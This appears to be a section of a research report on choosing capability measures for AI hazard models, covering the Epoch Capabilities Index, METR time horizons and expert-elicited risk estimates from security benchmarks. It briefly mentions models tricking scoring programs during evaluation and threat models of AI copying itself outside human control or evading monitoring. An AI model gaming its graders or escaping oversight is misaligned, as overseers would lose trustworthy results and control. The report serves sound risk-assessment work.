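A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers run it on the finished model, so the score reflects reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses but very different benchmark scores. Outsiders can also run the same benchmark on models from several companies and compare the results directly.

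A single benchmark makes a poor covariate because it can't distinguish between models across all the years from which a hazard model pools exposure. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to full marks. A benchmark hard enough for today's models is too hard to separate older ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

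An index stays useful longer than a single benchmark, because its maintainers can add harder tests as old ones become too easy, and its score has no maximum. It may also track ability better than most individual benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues used their index to predict METR's separately measured time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models can complete. The index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

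### From capability to score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = s(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. At x = 0 it gives 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

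On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with a capability of 127 has x = 0.1 × (127 − 140) = −1.3, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^1.3), or about 21 percent. A model with a capability of 149 has x = 0.1 × (149 − 140) = 0.9, so its expected score is about 71 percent.

The same formula can be used to estimate capability from a score p, because ln(p/(1 − p)) equals a(C − D). On the same benchmark, a score of 60 percent gives 0.405, which puts the model's capability at about 144, 4 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. A rise from 95 to 97 percent corresponds to about 5 points, the same as a rise from 50 to 63 percent. A few badly written questions can therefore distort the capability estimate from a nearly saturated benchmark.

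Slopes differ considerably between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its expected score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 points to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

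### Fitting all the numbers together

Nobody knows a benchmark's difficulty or slope in advance, so analysts estimate both from the same scores they use to estimate capability. They can do this because some models have scores on more than one benchmark.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second. The corresponding values of x are +1 and −1, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. Model A was tested only on the first benchmark and scored 88 percent, so its capability is 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B was tested only on the second and scored 50 percent, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A and B are therefore equally capable, although they share no benchmark and their raw scores differ by 38 percentage points.

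A real fit does this for every model and benchmark at once, with unknown slopes and noisy scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each number it estimates. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The published ECI is the average of the plausible values, with a 90 percent interval. Each benchmark can have its own level of noise, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 100 percent. If a benchmark's scores typically differ from the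 prediction by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50 percent, they differ by 6 points when it is 90 percent. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to receive an ECI.

The ECI fit doesn't use release date, developer or training compute. If it did, checking whether incidents vary by date or developer among systems with equal ECI would be partly circular.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the raw units of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. o3 was therefore 0.70 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, out of the 0.84 units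 separating the two reference models, which converts to 130 + 20 × 0.70/0.84 = 146.7. Its current ECI is 147.1, so its position has hardly moved despite new data and a new fitting method. It is harder to determine whether a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI fits all the scores in the index jointly and warns that a model's score may shift slightly when other models' results arrive, so researchers should record which edition of the index they used in a hazard model. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. An inflated score makes a weak system look strong. Its months of use without incident then count as evidence about strong systems, and the estimated hazard at high scores is too low.

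### The indices of Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's internal version, AECI, applies the same method to a larger, mostly private collection of tests. According to the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this collection covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and Anthropic combines it with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the private and public sets, so AECI and ECI values aren't directly comparable.

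A company has good reasons to keep such an index. It can score models that outsiders can't access, including ones it hasn't released or never will, and it can choose tests that suit its own concerns. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a best guess that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, while mathematics influences the public ECI more at the upper end. If the feared catastrophe begins with AI speeding up AI research, AECI is probably the more relevant index.

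AECI is the main public measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR staff prepared while working inside the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the preceding year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure depends on which models METR includes. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

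Such differences matter for hazard forecasts. Suppose the earlier pace was 10 index points a year and hazard doubles every 10 points. At 1.9 times that pace, hazard grows by a factor of 3.7 in a year. At 1.4 times, it grows by a factor of 2.6.

Outsiders can't check a private index, and its contents change. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes Anthropic's statement that it scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. The new chart also shows slightly different values for earlier models. Bot Mutiny also cites METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

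METR's own index, MCI, appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that bear on accelerating AI research. An evaluator that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on developers' reports, which may include only favorable results. It can also hold the testing conditions constant and choose tasks relevant to a particular danger. The drawback is that MCI covers a narrower range of tasks than ECI.

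### How many dimensions the scores have

All these indices assume that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues adopt this assumption for simplicity but write that it is "of course not the case". In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

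The most detailed recent evidence on frontier models comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), an August study of a public leaderboard. It uses 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu began by computing the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. Each benchmark was standardised to a variance of 1, so the total is 12, and the first component accounts for 9.53 of this, or 79.4 percent. The second accounts for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random data of the same size could easily produce, so the usual rule keeps only one dimension.

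Zhu then asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and the use of software tools, measure something separate. Two tests gave opposite answers. The structural test looks for a distinct group of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together after removing the effect of release date. The economic benchmarks did not form such a group under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

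The predictive test holds out one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variation, and a three-dimensional summary explained 81 percent. The second reduced squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it appeared only with linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees predicted less well overall, and they did better with the single average. The three-dimensional summary also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the additional structure isn't specific to economic work.

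Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. With only 96 configurations, a second dimension has to be large to pass the structural test, while a small gain in prediction is detectable. The most reasonable reading is that further dimensions exist but add little to the prediction of benchmark scores.

Release date explains about half of the variation in the leading factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the interval for the drop includes zero. A single index may therefore work better for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model than for comparing two models from the same month.

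*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, May 2026) compared six possible structures of model ability, using individual questions from six benchmarks and more than 4,000 open models. It tested how well each structure could tell right answers from wrong ones in data it had not used, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One general factor reached 0.90. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark reached 0.95 and had the lowest average error. Six freely correlated abilities with no general factor reached only 0.73, a sign of overfitting. The result supports a general index, although the index would leave out real differences between benchmarks. Many of the models are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests, and it may not represent the frontier.

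Epoch AI partly addresses the problem by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one, all on the same scale. A model can thus have four scores instead of one. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares two leading models:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
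| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

If hazard doubles every 10 points, GPT-6 Astra is about 15 percent more hazardous than Fable 5.1 on the general index. For a catastrophe that depends on software engineering, Fable 5.1 is about 23 percent more hazardous than GPT-6 Astra on the specialised index. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any AI hazard estimate, so the general index is a decent approximation for mainstream models like these.

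### Why the remainder can matter for a rare hazard

An index that explains a large share of the variance in benchmark scores captures most of the differences between most models. But a rare hazard may come mainly from the few systems that are unusually good at one dangerous skill, and the index describes those systems worst.

A general benchmark index could rank systems well on average and still miss most of what makes particular ones dangerous. Suppose a dangerous skill behaves like the average benchmark in Zhu's data, with 79.4 percent of its variance explained by the common factor and the remaining 20.6 percent independent of that factor. The remainder then has a standard deviation of √0.206, or 0.45, measured in standard deviations of the skill. If each standard deviation of skill multiplies hazard by ten, a system whose remainder is two standard deviations above average has about 10^0.9,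 or 8, times the hazard of a typical system with the same index score. If the remainder also follows a normal distribution, the most hazardous 15 percent of systems at any given score account for half of the hazard at that score.

A general index most clearly risks understating the hazard from specialised models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable within its field. A model trained intensively for hacking could therefore have a modest general score and a high hazard. An index can also overstate hazard. If a catastrophe requires several skills at once, a model's weakest skill may be what prevents it, and a gain in another skill, such as mathematics, would then raise the index without raising the hazard.

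The 79.4 percent also describes only the tests in the dataset. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work. Differences between models in their ability to deceive people or evade monitoring would not contribute to the variance in such data. When researchers choose different tests, they find different dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same family of methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the variation: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These are tendencies more than abilities, but they also affect hazard.

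An index for a particular hazard would need tests chosen for that hazard, but a benchmark's name is only a rough guide to what it measures. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method from September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to identify the capabilities they involve. It could help select questions relevant to a given hazard.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared its index with performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a trial of six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data center at a contractor's level.

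GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the two highest ECI scores and are roughly tied, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. If the task grades behaved like a benchmark with a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, this gap would equal roughly 4 to 11 index points under the ECI formula. If hazard doubles every 10 points, Fable 5.2 would be 1.3 to 2.2 times as hazardous as GPT-6.2 Astra, although their ECI scores would predict nearly equal hazard.

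Six models and one employer are a small sample, and Epoch's work is mostly research and analysis of AI, which may suit some models better than others. The weaknesses Hong found are still informative. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Benchmarks with short, checkable answers give little information about these weaknesses, but a model that can't recognise its own poor work would probably struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan, including a harmful one.

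## The case for task-horizon length

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Length means the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when AI agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

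The main advantage of task-horizon length is that it is measured in human working time. An analyst can estimate how many hours a skilled person would need to carry out a harmful plan and compare that with a model's horizon, whereas an ECI of 150 is informative only beside other models' scores. The scale also has no upper limit, because there is always a longer task.

Many of the catastrophes that researchers fear would also require a long series of unsupervised actions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* with such dangers in mind, for example an AI that develops weapons by itself or copies itself and adapts outside human control. Benchmarks of short questions mostly test single steps, but METR observes in a post of the same title (2025) that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than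 with any single step.

### How METR measures a horizon

The first version of the test had 170 tasks in three groups. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from the HCAST collection and take from a minute to about 30 hours. They include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and rewriting part of a financial program to make it run 30 times faster (8 hours). The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

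METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs where the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

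The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and the left side is the log-odds of success. This is the logistic formula behind the ECI, except that it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the scores. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β.

Suppose a model succeeds on 86 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of 8-hour tasks. The log-odds of success fall by 3.0, from about 1.8 to −1.2. Eight hours is five doublings of 15 minutes, so β, the fall per doubling, is 0.6. The log-odds reach 0, a success rate of 50 percent, after 1.8/0.6, or three, doublings of 15 minutes, so the model's horizon is two hours. METR's own fit works on the same principle but uses every task separately and gives less weight to groups of similar tasks.

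METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it doesn't test every model. As of mid-2026, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A hazard model that uses horizons has to leave out the exposure from untested models or estimate their horizons from other data. A measured horizon is available for a deployment decision only if the developer gives evaluators early access.

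### The 80 percent horizon and the rate of failure

A model's 80 percent horizon is shorter than its 50 percent horizon because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In the example above, 80 percent corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which is 2.3 doublings below the two-hour 50 percent horizon, or about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth of 50 percent horizons. On the same curve as the example, the 99 percent horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

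Some analysts use a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to a set of mathematical programming problems:

p = e^(−μt)

This is the survival formula for a constant hazard, but the event is the model's failure at its task. A 50 percent horizon of two hours gives a μ of 0.693/120, or about 0.006 failures per minute of human working time. The 80 percent horizon would then be 39 minutes, about a third as long. On the Project Euler problems, the models ranked in much the same order under the exponential and logistic curves.

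The failure rate μ has the same mathematical form as the hazard of a catastrophe, but it counts failures to do what somebody asked per minute of human working time, whereas the hazard counts catastrophes per month of use. The two rates probably move in opposite directions, because doubling a model's horizon halves μ, but the more capable model is presumably more dangerous. Using μ as the hazard of catastrophe would therefore imply that AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable.

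### What a horizon suggests about hazard

Analysts can use horizons to argue for a value of b, the slope of hazard against capability. Suppose a catastrophe requires a plan that would take a human expert 160 hours, or four working weeks, and that success follows the curve in the example, with a β of 0.6. A model with a 2-hour horizon would succeed about 2 percent of the time, one with a 12-hour horizon about 10 percent, and one with a 40-hour horizon about 23 percent. As long as the probability is small, each doubling of the horizon multiplies it by nearly e^0.6, or 1.8. b is therefore about 0.6 per doubling if models attempt such plans equally often at every level of capability.

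That is a rough starting value, because a stronger model may attempt harmful plans more or less often than a weaker one. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while a real plan would have to overcome people and systems that resist it.

The 10 percent success rate also has two possible meanings. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance, 20 attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. But if the model could always carry out one plan in ten and never the other nine, 20 attempts at the same plan would still have only a 10 percent chance of success. The evidence falls between these two cases. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity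 of AI time horizons*, found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent. A thousand copies of a model trying the same plan are therefore much less dangerous than a thousand independent attempts, though copies that each tried a different plan would be a greater concern.

### METR's results up to November 2026

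Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the longest task horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. A year later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, an increase of almost four doublings.

METR published a revised time-horizon chart in November 2026, in the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues that also contains its index, MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that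 recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that doubling rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

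Reinforcement learning is probably one reason for the difference, because it is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. METR's original tasks are all scored automatically, so they are the kind of work developers can most easily train for. A longer horizon on these tasks may not mean an equal improvement in judgement. That matters less for an attack on a computer system, which gives quick, clear feedback on each step, than for a long campaign to gain power over institutions, which doesn't.

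### Uncertainty at the long end

METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 12.5 times the lower one, or about 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the interval covers about 13 months of progress. In the 160-hour plan example, a model at the lower limit would succeed about 5 percent of the time and a model at the upper limit about 32 percent.

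Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the interval is so wide. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for them were more often guessed than measured. The suite was also nearly saturated. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent lies near or beyond the end of the data.

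In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. Task length has no upper limit as a unit, but the best models had reached the limit of what the suite could reliably measure. The longer tasks in the November update should raise that limit. However, METR estimated the lengths of those tasks, and a person would have to work for weeks to check a single estimate.

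Cotra also doubts whether horizons of several weeks mean much. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller ones. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size by splitting it up and passing the parts to copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But to the extent that it does work, hazard could rise sharply around that point and then depend little on further increases in horizon, a pattern that a log-linear formula would miss.

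One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's length by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of one person's working time. Work that a team can divide would then count as shorter, so only work that must be done in sequence would count as long.

### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of every horizon depends on the accuracy of METR's task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29 percent of the tasks, usually because too few people had completed them. For the rest, METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are if the people who failed would have needed longer to succeed.

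*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. The confidence intervals for horizons became 14 percent wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

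How these errors affect a hazard model depends on how the model uses the horizons. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, every reading is too high by 1.2 doublings. In the log-linear formula, this shift changes only h0, so b and the comparisons between models stay the same. But the shift would matter for a rule that required safeguards at a fixed horizon, such as 40 hours. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, which the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for the easy tasks, which could change the doubling time.

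Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve whose slope can vary, to the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in an almost straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

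The correction mainly affects models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moves some of their estimates outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line give nearly the same result.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from the scores, much as the ECI does. After rescaling, these estimates explained 99.6 percent of the variation in the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's figures therefore seem to work well as ability scores, even in the range where they are less accurate as times. The spline stops at about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and the line could bend again beyond that. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is already past that point.

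### The dispute over real work

OpenAI's reports on AI research inside the company give two different impressions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) described how coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), this second report found that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. If these two kinds of task are about equally long, length is a poor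 predictor of which of them an agent can do. With a β of 0.6, the difference in success would correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons for matched models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The estimated frontier horizon on September 1, also at 80 percent success, was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

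The benchmark horizons in this comparison are estimated from ECI scores, not measured by METR. For a model beyond the range of METR's suite, the estimate extrapolates the relationship between ECI scores and horizons past the data. Naam's post also responds to critics who say that the ECI may be the wrong basis and that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

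A third objection is that some real requests are impossible. METR had people complete its original tasks to confirm that they were possible, but employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 80 percent of them overall. Such requests lower the 80 percent horizon much more than the 50 percent horizon. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours, which is about ten times the 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes, if both figures describe similar agents. On METR's tasks the ratio is about five.

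A more important reason for the gap may be whose time is used to measure task length. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. Models' results on those problems matched their benchmark horizons only when Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times. If OpenAI measures task length by how long its own experienced staff would need, a factor of 5 to 18 could appear without any difference in the models' ability. That would leave a factor of about 2 to 7 of the 33-fold gap unexplained.

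Messier work could account for much of the rest. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold gap is compatible with its account of the measure, but less compatible with popular readings of the chart, in which a horizon of a week means that AI can replace an employee for a week.

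A constant gap does little harm to a hazard model. Dividing every horizon by 33 lowers every reading by five doublings, which again changes only h0. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks that employees assign may have changed as they learned what the agents could do. If the difference in growth rates persists, however, the slope b will depend on which horizon the analyst uses.

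## The case for results on dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that a particular catastrophe would require, such as finding security flaws in software or guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Training compute, general indices and time horizons are only indirect evidence of these abilities. An analyst worried about attacks on computer networks can test the model on security tasks instead of inferring its skill from its performance on other tasks.

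### Why these tests are closest to the hazard

A general index can fail to reflect intensive training for hacking, and it can rise with a gain in mathematics that makes no catastrophe more likely. Scores on hacking tasks would rise with the hacking training but not with the gain in mathematics. In Prentice's terms, a treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome without affecting the surrogate if the surrogate is itself a step toward the outcome.

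Different catastrophes require different abilities, so each needs its own covariate. With three types, for example attacks on infrastructure, biological attacks and loss of control, the log-linear formula becomes a sum:

h = h1 · exp(b1x1) + h2 · exp(b2x2) + h3 · exp(b3x3)

Two models with the same average score on dangerous-capability tests can have different total hazards. Suppose there are three hazards, each starting at 0.0005 a month and doubling with each unit gained on its own test. If a new model gains two units on the first test and nothing on the others, the total hazard rises from 0.0015 to 0.003 a month. If it instead gains two thirds of a unit on every test, its average score is the same, but the total rises only to about 0.0024.

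However, the analyst now has to estimate three slopes from a record with no catastrophes in it. The analyst can't use that record to divide up the hazard, because the 3/T limit applies to the sum and any one of the three terms could account for nearly all of it. The sum also leaves out every danger for which nobody has written a test, whereas a general index might at least rise along with such a danger.

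### From a test score to a probability

A test score isn't a probability of harm, so it has to enter a hazard model through some account of how the harm would happen. For deliberate attacks, a common starting point is

rate of successful attacks = N · f · p1 · p2 · … · pk

where N is the number of groups that might try, f is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the p's are the chances of success at each step, given success at the steps before it. Suppose there are 10 groups, each makes two attempts a year, and the four steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6. An attempt then succeeds 3 percent of the time, which gives 0.6 successful attacks a year, or 0.05 a month. Multiplying by the share of attacks that would be catastrophic turns this into a hazard rate.

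If AI raises the second probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the rate doubles. Small increases also compound, so if AI raised all six factors by 20 percent, the rate would roughly triple, although no single change would look alarming.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to estimate one of these probabilities from test results. They used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. Each has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed in a competition. In their scenario, a criminal group attacks a large company, and they chose the step in which the group prepares its malicious software. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated a 25 percent chance of success at this step without AI.

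The researchers showed experts in security and AI five puzzles, with solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest one its AI could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle. They answered alone, discussed the puzzle in one of two panels, then revised their answers.

Seven of the 20 invited experts completed the exercise. The researchers dropped two because they had misunderstood the question. On average, the remaining five thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. For a model that could pass every test, the estimate was between 40 and 65 percent.

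That last range is wide mostly because the two groups disagreed. On the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave final answers of 70, 70 and 75 percent, while the two in the other group both gave 38. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from an AI that can solve hard technical problems. The second thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real operations, which are messier, and that using an AI well is itself a rare skill. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements are meaningful for real use.

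Solve time doubles about 5.6 times between the easiest and hardest puzzles, so the answers can be turned into slopes. The first group's average estimate rose from 28 to about 72 percent over that range, which gives a b of about 0.17 per doubling for this step alone. The second group's rose from 25.5 to 38 percent, a b of about 0.07. Because the steps' probabilities multiply, their slopes add, and four steps like this one would give a b of about 0.68 from the first group's estimates and 0.29 from the second's. Five people are far too few to settle on either number, and some of them noticed that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed their estimates upward.

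### Chaining the steps together

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach from one step to a whole scenario. The analyst chooses a scenario, breaks it into parts, and uses historical data and expert review to estimate what each part would be without AI. The analyst then chooses a benchmark relevant to each part, and experts estimate how the part would change at about five levels of performance on that benchmark. Finally, a computer combines the estimates.

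If a scenario has only one route, the probability of success is the product of its steps. If there are several routes, and success on each is independent of the others, the probability that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)…(1 − Pm)

Two routes with chances of 3 and 5 percent therefore give 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 7.9 percent.

Experts give a best guess for each quantity, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from these ranges and calculates the total risk each time, which produces a distribution of total risk instead of a single figure. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so an expert's pessimism about one step carries over to the next.

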